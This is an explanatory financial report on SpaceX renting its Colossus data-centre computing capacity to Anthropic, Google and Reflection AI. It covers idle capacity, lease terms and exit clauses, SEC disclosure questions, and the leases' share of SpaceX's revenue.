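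## How did SpaceX come to rent computing power to its rivals?

SpaceX first leased out chips that Grok was not using. In 2025, when Colossus 1 was running at less than half its capacity, several executives suggested that Musk rent out the rest to recover some of the cost, according to IT之家. He refused, and changed his mind only in April 2026, when Anthropic asked him for capacity.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion. If SpaceX was using less than half of it, more than $6 billion worth of buildings and equipment was idle. AI chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear. Epoch AI's estimate is for the site as it stood in 2026, so the 2025 figure may have been somewhat lower.

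Anthropic may not have been the first outside customer. On 15 April, Business Insider reported that xAI would supply tens of thousands of GPUs to Cursor, then an independent company, to train its programming model Composer 2.5. Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026), which relays the report, calls this xAI's first major step into selling computing power to other AI developers. It is unclear whether Musk agreed to the Cursor deal before or after Anthropic's approach. Cursor was an easier customer to accept because SpaceX was working closely with it and soon disclosed that it might buy the company, as Peers recounts in *What SpaceX’s Cursor Deal Says About xAI*. Since SpaceX bought Cursor in August, any rent Cursor pays has been a transfer within SpaceX and no longer adds to its revenue.

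### How can a data centre stand half idle?

A finished data centre with power and a full set of chips can still go largely unused. At SpaceX, the reported causes are slow connections, mismatched chips, inefficient software and too few users.

Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, describes the first two, citing people familiar with the matter. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as one machine. But the other two campuses are more than ten miles from Colossus 1, and the network equipment was ageing. Chips training a model must combine their results before any can begin the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, each step involves combining about a trillion adjustments, so a slow link between two sites leaves the chips at both idle.

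Mismatched chips cause a similar delay. Colossus 1 contains Nvidia's Hopper chips, the newer Blackwell generation and some older processors. If a new chip finishes its share of a step in one second and an old one needs two, the new chip spends half its time waiting. Engineers can give the old chips less to do, but that makes the software more complicated. Colossus 2 and 3 use Blackwell chips more uniformly. SpaceX confirmed the mixture in Colossus 1 when it announced the Anthropic lease, listing Hopper H100 and H200 chips alongside Blackwell GB200s, but the claim that the mixture hampered Grok depends on anonymous sources.

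The evidence about software comes from an internal memo. The Information reported, citing a person who had seen the data, that xAI's "model FLOPs utilisation" was about 11% in the spring. This is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum arithmetic that goes into building or running a model. A researcher at a rival company said most competitors find it hard to get above 40%, but called 11% appallingly low. At 11%, xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs did about as much useful work as 140,000 would at 40%. Some waste is normal, because researchers tend to train in bursts and then stop to study the results.

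The 11% figure measures something different from the report that Colossus 1 was less than half used. A chip can be in use all day and still score 11% if it spends most of that time waiting for data. The memo's figure also covers all of the company's chips, but Wccftech applied it to Colossus 1 alone, which makes that site look emptier than the evidence shows.

Weak demand for Grok is the simplest explanation, and The Information preferred it when the Anthropic deal became public. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated that Grok was bringing in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. Grok's downloads also fell from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story*. This drop helps explain why Musk had little reason to keep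 Colossus 1 free for Grok in the spring, but not why half of the site had already stood idle in 2025.

Technical problems alone do not explain why SpaceX had spare capacity, although Musk denied that weak demand had left him with a lot of it. The problems make Colossus 1 a poor place to train a very large model, but Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* notes that the site can still run finished ones. A small group of chips can answer a user's question without waiting for the rest of the building. If Grok had had enough users, SpaceX could have filled Colossus 1 with their questions. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* therefore goes too far in arguing that SpaceX leased the site because of its faults and not because it had capacity to spare.

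### From "evil" to customer in three months

SpaceX and Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that Anthropic would lease all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within the month. Anthropic planned to use it to serve paying Claude subscribers. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) gives the same number of chips, but much of it is about data centres in orbit. Anthropic had "expressed interest" in helping to develop several gigawatts of these, though this was not a binding commitment.

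In February, Musk responded to the announcement that investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion by writing on X that the company was "evil" and "misanthropic" and hated Western civilisation (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). In May, he wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, that he "was impressed", and that nobody there had set off his "evil detector".

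Musk may have been sincere, but he also had practical reasons. He said he was "ok leasing Colossus 1" after those meetings because SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Anthropic had made its approach in April, so he was probably judging the company's character during negotiations. Musk compared the lease to SpaceX's launch business, which launches satellites for Starlink's competitors. The comparison is fair because SpaceX routinely sold to rivals, although doing so was new for his AI company.

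Anthropic was getting Colossus 1, but xAI was keeping the larger Colossus 2. Willison, a software developer, pointed this out the next day, correcting observers who had concluded that Musk was abandoning Grok. He also noted that the night before the announcement, xAI had given developers less than two weeks' notice that it was retiring several older models, including Grok 4.1 Fast. He wondered whether xAI had been running them at Colossus 1. If so, SpaceX had to displace some of its own customers to make room for Anthropic, but nobody has confirmed this.

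### Leasing spreads to Colossus 2

Musk had said that SpaceX would use Colossus 2 entirely for Grok and its other AI tools, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. By late May, less than a month later, it was known that Anthropic's lease also covered part of Colossus 2, and Willison added a correction to his post in June. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, puts Anthropic's total at roughly 325,000 GPUs, about 100,000 more than the May announcement mentioned.

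Musk was still presenting the arrangement as temporary. On 28 May he wrote that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years", though he thought it might end up doing so. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* noted that the company's stock-market filing had not mentioned a six-month lease.

Then, in early June, SpaceX disclosed an agreement to provide Google with capacity equivalent to about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October, mainly at Colossus 2. This was a bigger change of policy than the Anthropic deal, because SpaceX had built Colossus 2 for training, whereas it had found Colossus 1 hard to use for that.

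Later in June, ten days after SpaceX listed its shares, news came of a lease to Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-source models. Reflection pays $150 million a month, about a sixth of Google's rent, for the use of GB300 chips, an advanced Blackwell type, at Colossus 2. The reported total is $6.3 billion, but Wccftech reports that payments run from July 2026 to June 2029, which would come to only $5.4 billion. The higher figure would fit a contract lasting until the end of 2029.

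Nvidia had invested $800 million in Reflection, which is now renting Nvidia chips that SpaceX bought (Axios, *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*, 2026). Some of the demand for SpaceX's capacity therefore depends on money from its chip supplier. This matters little for now because Reflection is a small part of the rental business, but it makes Reflection's lease weaker evidence of independent demand than Anthropic's.

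By July, SpaceX was looking for customers beyond the AI developers. It was in talks to provide the Pentagon with computing capacity worth billions of dollars, the Wall Street Journal reported on 17 July. SpaceX employees had also discussed undercutting neoclouds such as CoreWeave on price, according to Rooprai, who summarised the article for Reuters. A company leasing out only a few spare machines would have little reason to plan this, so some people at SpaceX were by then thinking of leasing as a lasting business.

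SpaceX's talks with Microsoft over the summer do not appear to have produced a lease. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft CEO Nadella Says SpaceX Lease Depends on Available Capacity* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on 18 November that the company would rent from SpaceX if capacity were available. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, more than five times what Anthropic had taken in May, and Anthropic had signed and amended further agreements up to October. On Nadella's account, SpaceX had no room for Microsoft, although about a year earlier it had been unable to fill its first data centre.

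### Why did Musk change course?

SpaceX rented out computing power largely to earn money from idle machines. It had already paid for Colossus 1, so the main extra costs of leasing it were electricity and a fairly small staff. Chkaiban expected the Anthropic deal to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit. The agreed rent was higher, at $15 billion a year, partly because it also covered chips at Colossus 2.

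Musk turned down the idea of renting out the machines in 2025, even though they were already idle. By the following spring, however, SpaceX had moved its training to Colossus 2, a single customer was willing to take all of Colossus 1, and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The dates support the third of these as a motive. SpaceX filed its listing documents confidentially on 1 April, heard from Anthropic that month, announced the lease on 6 May and listed on 12 June. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) that the deal would help "shore up" SpaceX's finances before the listing. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* adds that it would spare Musk a multibillion-dollar write-down, the charge a company takes when an asset is worth less than its accounts show. Roytburg's analysts also said that investors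 pay roughly twice as much for each dollar of expected profit at the big cloud companies as at Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so an investor who thought of SpaceX as a cloud company would accept a higher share price.

The listing is a good explanation for the timing of the first deals but a weaker one for the later deals, because SpaceX signed up Reflection and negotiated with the Pentagon and Microsoft after selling its shares. Still, pressure from investors continued after June. eWeek notes that SpaceX needs several profitable quarters before it can join the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Many investment funds would then have to buy its shares.

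Musk's rivalry with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is probably the least important of the proposed motives. Musk was in the middle of a lawsuit against OpenAI when he made the deal with Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest competitor. Ben Pouladian, who researches technology markets, wrote at the time, "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner". Musk has since said that SpaceX's outlook assumes no sales of computing power to OpenAI (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says*, 2026). The feud may well determine whom he refuses to supply, but it does not explain why he started leasing at all, and SpaceX still negotiated with Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

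## What do the Anthropic and Google contracts say?

If neither side ends the leases early, Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion and Google about $30.4 billion by the end of 2029. But either customer can leave in the spring of 2027, and SpaceX can end the leases on the same terms. At the start of December 2026, the two customers still had to pay roughly $16 billion to $22 billion in future rent, even if they left as early as possible.

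SpaceX has not filed the contracts, but it summarized both leases in the documents for its listing in May and June. Anthropic described its lease, which had grown a great deal by then, in a registration statement filed on 26 October. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' descriptions. Cape Fear, a newsletter about company filings, discloses that it uses Anthropic's Claude in its research, but it quotes the filings closely enough for readers to check its arithmetic.

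| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Full fee starts | July 2026 | December 2026 (expected) | October 2026 |
| Lease runs until | May 2029 | some time in 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total if nobody leaves | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion | about $30.4 billion |
| First chance to give notice | August 2026 | January and March 2027 | January 2027 |
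| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | about early April and late May 2027 | about 1 April 2027 |

### From $1.25 billion a month to $3.1 billion

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their first agreements on 3 May. They announced the partnership three days later but did not disclose the terms, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted.

SpaceX disclosed the price in the prospectus it made public on 20 May. According to the passage Willison (2026) quoted that day, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brings the capacity into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its headline. The 35 months from July 2026 to May 2029 come to $43.75 billion. SpaceX has not published the reduced fee, but the first two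 months could add at most $2.5 billion.

For the roughly 325,000 GPUs in the final prospectus of 12 June, Anthropic was therefore paying about $3,850 a month each.

At the end of September, Reuters reported that a draft of Anthropic's listing documents put the maximum value of the SpaceX contract at $84.5 billion. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) ("Anthropic and SpaceX sign computing deal worth up to $84.5 billion, cancellable on 90 days' notice") compared this with a minimum of $42.5 billion under the earlier terms. The $42.5 billion figure counts one month too few, but the lease had still nearly doubled in value without any announcement. The notice period was still 90 days.

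Less than four weeks later, the ceiling had risen to $120.5 billion. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, the fee will be about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times what they agreed in the spring. The draft Reuters saw may have been some weeks old, so the last $36 billion may have been added over more than a month.

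Most of the increase probably pays for more machines, since the full fee depends on SpaceX delivering them. The extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 480,000 more GPUs at Anthropic's original average price, or about 220,000 at the higher price Google pays. The lower number is more plausible because SpaceX is now installing newer chips than many of those in Colossus 1, and newer chips cost more to rent.

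SpaceX's accounts are consistent with a lease that was growing over the summer. Customer B, the unnamed buyer that Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, paid about $5.03 billion in the third quarter. That averages about $1.68 billion a month, more than the rate in the June prospectus but well below the rate due in December.

### When does Anthropic's lease end?

The June terms set May 2029 as the final month. Anthropic's October filing says only that the terms extend "into 2029", and its figures are inconsistent with a May end date.

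At $3.1 billion a month, the 30 months from December 2026 to May 2029 come to $93 billion. To reach the $120.5 billion ceiling by then, Anthropic would have had to pay the other $27.5 billion between May and November 2026. That would be $3.9 billion a month, more than the full fee, while SpaceX was still delivering the machines. So either the lease now runs past May 2029, or the ceiling includes money that Anthropic has no commitment to spend even if it keeps the lease to the end.

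Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic would reach the $120.5 billion ceiling between late July and early December 2029. The range is wide because Anthropic's payments while capacity was building up are unknown. The third-quarter payments narrow it to between mid-October and early December 2029, assuming Anthropic paid $5.03 billion from July to September, paid no more than $2.5 billion for May and June, and paid at a rate between the third-quarter rate and the full rate in October and November.

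A date in the autumn of 2029 would also match SpaceX's usual practice. Its third-quarter report describes its cloud contracts as "typically three years". The first Anthropic agreements date from May 2026 and were to end in May 2029, and Google's dates from June 2026 and ends in June 2029. Three years from the October 2026 amendments would be October 2029.

### What Google agreed to

SpaceX disclosed the Google lease in a supplement to its prospectus on 5 June, the day the companies signed it. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Over 33 months that comes to $30.4 billion, which Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) rounded down. In return, Google can use about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with the CPUs, memory and other equipment they need.

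Google is paying about $8,400 a month for each GPU, more than twice Anthropic's rate under the June terms. The age of the chips probably explains part of the difference, since much of Anthropic's capacity was in Colossus 1, which has older Hopper processors, while Google's is mainly at Colossus 2. Google also signed a month later, when buyers were short of chips.

The agreement required SpaceX to give Google access to all the promised GPUs by 30 September. If SpaceX missed that deadline, it had one more month to deliver. If it still had not done so, according to Virginia Business, Google could end the agreement immediately or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionally less.

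The deadline suggests that SpaceX was renting out machines it did not yet have. Cape Fear Advisors argued in July, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, that a company with 110,000 GPUs already running would have charged the full fee at once, and that by waiting until October SpaceX gave up $2.76 billion in fees from July to September. The inference is good, although Google may have needed some of that time to prepare its own software. SpaceX had a realistic chance of meeting the deadline, since it would have finished on 4 September if it took the same 91 days it had needed for the first cluster at Colossus 2.

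Google's exit clause is similar to Anthropic's but depends on a calendar date. After 31 December 2026, either Google or SpaceX may end the lease on 90 days' notice. Notice given on 1 January 2027 would end it on 1 April. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, rightly put this clause next to Musk's remark of 28 November that Google was interested in renting more, since Google may want more capacity and still value the right to give it up.

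### Why did the *Times* say $800 million?

In its November report, the *New York Times* put Google's rent at about $800 million a month. Adding Anthropic's $3.1 billion gives the $3.9 billion total that other outlets repeated. The total would be slightly over $4 billion if Google's rent were $920 million, as in SpaceX's filing, instead of $800 million.

Google may have received fewer chips than it ordered. Under the late-delivery clause, a fee of $800 million would correspond to about 95,700 GPUs, 13% fewer than the 110,000 in the contract. The timing fits, since SpaceX's one-month grace period had ended before the *Times* published. However, there is no report that SpaceX missed the deadline or that Google asked for a reduction. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, still put the fee at about $920 million at the end of October, as did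 Popa a month later. This is only weak evidence that Google was paying the full amount, because both may have been repeating the June filing.

The lower figure could also be an average over the whole lease, which runs from June 2026, when Google signed, to June 2029. Dividing the $30.4 billion by those 37 months, instead of by the 33 months at the full rate, gives about $820 million.

The reduced fee for the build-up period is a less likely explanation, because it was due to end in September. An average seems the most likely of the three, because it doesn't assume an unreported event. But the *Times* had sources inside or close to SpaceX, and one of them may have known what Google was actually being charged. The contract price is $920 million either way, and the difference is about 3% of the two customers' combined rent.

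### The earliest way out

Anthropic's lease now consists of agreements with two different non-cancellable periods, one ending in January 2027 and the other in March. Either company can end an agreement after its non-cancellable period by giving 90 days' written notice.

The earliest exit dates depend on when in the month each period ends. If the first period ends at the very beginning of January and Anthropic gives notice at once, that agreement ends on 1 April. If the second ends at the beginning of March, immediate notice would end that agreement on 30 May. Cape Fear Advisors use early April and the end of May, but Anthropic's filing gives only the months. 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* ("SpaceX's largest single customer revealed"), takes the clause to mean that Anthropic can give notice after January and after March, which would put the exits at about 1 May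 and 29 June.

All of these dates assume that nobody can give notice during a non-cancellable period, which is the natural way to read the clause. If a company could give notice earlier, to take effect as soon as the period ended, the first exit could come in January.

Anthropic gives the $3.1 billion only as a combined figure, so it is unclear how much of the capacity the company could return in April and how much it would have to keep until the end of May. The difference could be large, because the agreement with the May date may cover most of the machines that SpaceX was still installing in the autumn.

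Cape Fear Advisors describe the October terms as longer than the June ones because the first chance to give notice moved from August to January. But the non-cancellable period may still be the three months stated in the final June prospectus. Three months from an amendment signed in October would end in January, and three months from the final delivery in December would end in March. On that reading, Anthropic has not agreed to a longer non-cancellable period, and the same three months start again each time it adds capacity.

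Under the June terms, either company could have given notice in August and left the lease by early November. Instead, they expanded it, which is some evidence that both were content with it, at least while computing power was scarce.

### How much of the money is certain?

Counting from December, when the full fee begins, Anthropic must pay for about four months under the agreement that can end in early April and for about six under the one that can end in late May. Without knowing how the fee divides between them, the best that can be said is that the firm amount lies between four and six months' rent for the whole lease:

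- four months at $3.1 billion: $12.4 billion
- six months at $3.1 billion: $18.6 billion

This is 10% to 15% of the $120.5 billion ceiling. The range rises to $15.5 billion to $21.7 billion if the non-cancellable periods run to the end of January and March. The range falls if SpaceX delivers the last machines late, because Anthropic owes the full fee only once it has all the capacity.

Google must pay $920 million a month from December to March, or about $3.7 billion. If counted from October, when the full fee starts, the firm amount is $5.5 billion, about 18% of the total.

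Together, Anthropic and Google still owe SpaceX $16 billion to $22 billion, even if they give notice to end their contracts. The contracts are worth up to about $151 billion combined, and Anthropic had already paid several billion dollars of that by December.

If no party acts, the assured amount will shrink further until all the non-cancellable periods are over. After that, SpaceX can count on only the next 90 days' rent at any time. At full capacity, that is about $9.3 billion from Anthropic and $2.8 billion from Google, or around $12 billion in all. The amount will stay at that level until someone gives notice or the leases approach their end in 2029.

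Cape Fear Advisors (2026) did a similar calculation in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* the day after SpaceX disclosed the Google lease, and found that about $9 billion of the combined $75 billion was firm. Their figure for Anthropic, $3.8 billion, was too low because they assumed that either side could give notice as soon as the agreements were signed, as the May version of the prospectus implied. But SpaceX had changed the wording on 1 June to say that the right to give notice began "after the initial three-month period", as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported at the time. Adding those three months raises Anthropic's commitment to as much as $7.5 billion and the firm total for both customers to about $13 billion. The correction does not change their main point that the sums in the headlines are the most SpaceX can receive and several times what it is owed.

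The firm amount is only a minimum and a poor guide to what SpaceX will probably earn, because customers that can leave may stay. A landlord whose tenants can all leave on three months' notice still usually collects rent for much longer. Lenders and shareholders need to know both the minimum and the likely revenue, because SpaceX pays for the buildings and chips long before it has collected three years' rent.

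### Who wanted the short term?

In posts on 28 May, Musk denied having committed Colossus for years and described the Anthropic arrangement as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He said the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", and that SpaceX might want the capacity back if computing power became very scarce.

Musk was describing the shortest possible lease. Eight days earlier, SpaceX had told investors in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay through May 2029, which is the longest possible lease, so both statements can be true. Under the amended prospectus, notice can't be given in the first three months and must then be 90 days, so the minimum is about 180 days. Taken literally, Musk's version has 180 days followed by another 90, and Anthropic could not have left before the end of January 2027. At the full fee, the extra 90 days would cost Anthropic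 almost $4 billion. Musk was probably using "180 days" for the whole minimum and counted the notice period twice.

A letter from SpaceX's lawyers to the US market regulator also supports the claim that SpaceX asked for the short term. They wrote on 1 June that flexibility was one reason the company had "negotiated for a termination provision". A company has to be more careful in such a letter than its chief executive does in a post on X. But both statements suited SpaceX that week, because Musk was reassuring people that Grok would not run short of chips and the lawyers were arguing that SpaceX did not depend on Anthropic. Neither statement rules out that Anthropic also wanted the option to terminate.

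Computing power under short-term commitments cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter, according to its amended registration statement of 2 November, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic says in the filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under commitments lasting several years. Customer B paid SpaceX almost the same amount, $5.03 billion, in that quarter. The match could be a coincidence, since Anthropic also rents from smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda, but most of the $5.0 billion most likely went to SpaceX.

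If so, Anthropic itself treats a lease that nominally runs to 2029 as a short-term commitment, and SpaceX negotiated well. A supplier that insists on the right to take back its computing power would normally have to charge less, but SpaceX kept that right and charged more than Anthropic's long-term suppliers do.

### The regulator's question

Staff at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX about the Anthropic agreements two weeks before the listing. The SEC reviews the documents of every company that wants to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's first draft drew 56 comments, considerably more than usual according to Deep Quarry, a newsletter on financial disclosure.

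On 29 May the staff noted the $1.25 billion monthly fee and asked SpaceX "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement". They cited Item 601(b)(10), which sets out the contracts a company must publish in full. A company need not publish contracts made in the ordinary course of business, with four exceptions. The relevant exception covers contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent".

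SpaceX replied three days later that renting out capacity was ordinary business and that it did not depend on Anthropic. It said that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", because such capacity was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It also argued that it could hardly depend on agreements that either side could leave on 90 days' notice without penalty. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June without filing the contracts.

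The first reason has held up fairly well, given that Microsoft and reportedly Google were interested in November. But it is still a forecast about a market that can change, and SpaceX made it when less than half as much was at stake as now.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a contract can be easy to end and still be one that a party depends on, just as an employee on three months' notice can depend entirely on their salary. SpaceX's total revenue was $18.7 billion in the year before the listing, and the Anthropic agreements alone were to bring in $15 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors argues that a company cannot present a contract as important enough to help sell its shares and then treat it as routine when the terms change. That is a fair complaint about how SpaceX informed investors, but it does not show that the lawyers misread the rule. The SEC's test is whether the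 company depends on the contract, which is narrower than whether investors would want to read it.

People who bought shares at the listing could not assess any of this, because the SEC initially keeps such letters confidential. It released these letters on 13 July, a month after trading began.

SpaceX has published less about Anthropic since then. Its second-quarter report on 4 August said customers could generally give notice after an initial period of "a number of months", which fits both the old terms and the new ones; the prospectus had said three months. No SpaceX filing between the prospectus and the end of October named Anthropic. Accounting rules require a company to disclose that a single customer supplies more than a tenth of its revenue, but not to name the customer. SpaceX also treated the amendments as ordinary business and did not announce them. Its shareholders learned that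 the lease had grown to as much as $120.5 billion when Anthropic published its own accounts.

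## Do the leases bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue?

Leases brought in about 40% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter for which it has published accounts, and cannot have brought in more than 48%. They will probably bring in slightly more than half from December, when Anthropic's full fee is due to start.

The summary of *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), published on 26 November, nevertheless states that SpaceX "now makes more than half its money" from those two customers. The claim most likely comes from the Super Intelligence segment, which passed half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. But that segment also includes Grok, Cursor and X.

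### Taking the segment apart

*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives the third-quarter revenue of all three segments, and The Next Web gives most of the figures for the previous quarter.

| Segment | Second quarter | Third quarter | Share of third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion | 51.9% |
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink) | $4.3 billion | $5.25 billion | 36.0% |
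| Space | $0.96 billion | $1.77 billion | 12.1% |
| Whole company | $7.8 billion | $14.58 billion | 100% |

Super Intelligence's share of revenue rose from a third to more than half in three months. Starlink's segment grew 22% but was no longer the largest.

EconoTimes reported a breakdown that leaves $7.02 billion for "solutions and infrastructure", which includes all the rent, after excluding $538 million from advertising. Even if all $7.02 billion came from leases, they would account for only 48.2% of SpaceX's revenue, about $266 million short of the $7.29 billion needed to reach half.

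The true share must be lower, because that line also includes Cursor and subscriptions to Grok and X. Cursor appears to have added $608 million after SpaceX bought it in August, but this figure is less certain than the others because the breakdown EconoTimes reported does not show Cursor separately. If the figure is right, leases brought in at most $6.41 billion, or 44% of revenue.

### Who are the two largest customers?

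In the third quarter, two customers each accounted for more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue, the threshold above which it must disclose them. The larger, Customer B, accounted for 34.5%, or about $5.03 billion.

Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic, citing one person who would not be named because the information was private. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, according to Stanciuc. Cape Fear Advisors call the connection "sound and short of certain", because neither company's filings make that link.

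By SpaceX's own figures, Customer B supplied 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.52 billion, and 24.2% over the first nine months of the year. Peers, in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*, puts first-half revenue at $12.5 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $27.1 billion. Customer B's share of that is $6.55 billion. Its payments in the second and third quarters add up to the same amount, which leaves almost nothing for January to March, at most about $50 million after allowing for rounding.

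Customer B therefore went from paying little or nothing in the winter to $5 billion a quarter by the summer. Anthropic fits this pattern because it began renting in May. No other known tenant does, because Google's full fee began only in October and Reflection AI pays just $150 million a month. Bloomberg's source was almost certainly right.

The check also gives a rough figure for the reduced fee Anthropic paid in May and June, which has not been published. If all of the $1.52 billion was rent for those two months, Anthropic paid about $760 million a month, or 61% of the full fee at that time.

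The other large customer supplied 16.6% of third-quarter revenue, about $2.42 billion, which happens to be close to three months of Google's rent. Together, the two customers supplied 51.1%, so anyone who assumed they were Anthropic and Google would conclude that the claim was true.

But the second customer is very probably the US government. 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*, reports that the same customer supplied about a fifth of revenue in 2025, before Google's lease existed, and that it is probably several government bodies counted together. Phillips (2026), in *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures*, also treats the government as a single customer and puts its share of 2025 revenue at 20.9%.

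The government's share of revenue has fallen, but its payments have more than doubled. In 2025 it accounted for 20.9% of about $18.7 billion in revenue, which averaged a little under $1 billion a quarter. Its payments also exceed the Space segment's entire revenue. If the identification is right, the government must be buying a lot besides rocket launches, most likely satellite communications.

### How much did all the leases bring in?

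The leases' share of revenue is at least Customer B's 34.5%, because SpaceX had other tenants. At $150 million a month from July, Reflection should have added $450 million in the third quarter. That would bring the leases to $5.48 billion, or 37.6% of revenue.

Second-quarter figures help estimate the upper end. Apart from Customer B's payments, the AI segment brought in about $1.04 billion that quarter, mostly from advertising, subscriptions and other sales connected with Grok and X. If those businesses brought in the same amount in the third quarter, subtracting that and Cursor's $608 million from the segment's $7.56 billion leaves $5.91 billion for the leases, or about 41% of company revenue.

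So the leases most likely supplied between 38% and 41% of SpaceX's revenue. The lower end is more plausible if Grok's sales grew over the summer, and SpaceX named wider use of Grok as one reason for the segment's growth. Excluding Reflection's lease, Anthropic and Google supplied at most about 37.5%.

In the second quarter, Customer B supplied only 59% of the segment's revenue. The Next Web also confused the segment with the leases when it wrote that SpaceX's AI money "came almost entirely" from renting out GPUs. That description fits the segment's growth much better, because revenue rose by about $1.8 billion in a year and more than four-fifths of the increase came from Customer B.

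### From December, probably just over half

At full fees, Anthropic will pay $3.1 billion a month and Google will pay $800 million to $920 million a month, for a total of $11.7 billion to $12.1 billion a quarter.

In the third quarter, SpaceX's revenue from everyone except Anthropic was $9.55 billion. If that amount stays the same, Anthropic and Google will supply 55% or 56% of revenue, depending on which figure for Google is right.

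This calculation assumes that SpaceX delivers all of Anthropic's machines on time, that both customers stay, and that SpaceX records each month's fee as revenue for that month. It also assumes that the rest of the company stops growing, which is the least realistic assumption.

SpaceX owned Cursor for only about half of the third quarter. If Cursor's sales continue at the same rate, a full quarter would add roughly another $600 million. Starlink's segment grew by about $950 million between the second and third quarters, and it could grow by that much again. The table shows the two customers' resulting share of revenue in a quarter at full fees.

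| Assumption | Rent from Anthropic and Google | SpaceX revenue | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google pays $800 million a month, other revenue unchanged | $11.7 billion | $21.2 billion | 55% |
| Google pays $920 million a month, other revenue unchanged | $12.1 billion | $21.6 billion | 56% |
| The same, plus a full quarter of Cursor and $950 million more from Starlink | $12.1 billion | $23.2 billion | 52% |
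| The same, plus another $950 million from Starlink | $12.1 billion | $24.1 billion | 50% |

Including Reflection's rent raises each of these shares by about two percentage points, so the leases as a whole are slightly more likely to bring in over half of SpaceX's revenue than the Anthropic and Google leases alone.

The share in the first two rows is probably also slightly too low. Google may have paid a reduced fee while SpaceX was installing the chips, and any such payment is already in the $9.55 billion, so the calculation counts it twice. The error is probably no more than about one percentage point.

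New leases would have a larger effect. SpaceX said in its third-quarter filing that further cloud agreements had increased the capacity it was preparing for outside customers, and Musk said on 28 November that Google wants to rent more. If SpaceX signs new tenants as quickly as it did over the summer, rent will grow faster than Starlink's revenue, and the leases' share of SpaceX's total revenue will keep rising.

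Late delivery would lower the leases' share of revenue. If other revenue is unchanged and Google pays $920 million a month, Anthropic has to pay at least $2.26 billion a month for the two leases to bring in half of SpaceX's revenue. That is 73% of Anthropic's full fee, so SpaceX could fall somewhat behind schedule and the leases would still reach half. If Starlink and Cursor grow as in the third row, Anthropic has to pay about $2.8 billion a month, which leaves much less room for delay.

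### What SpaceX's own target implies

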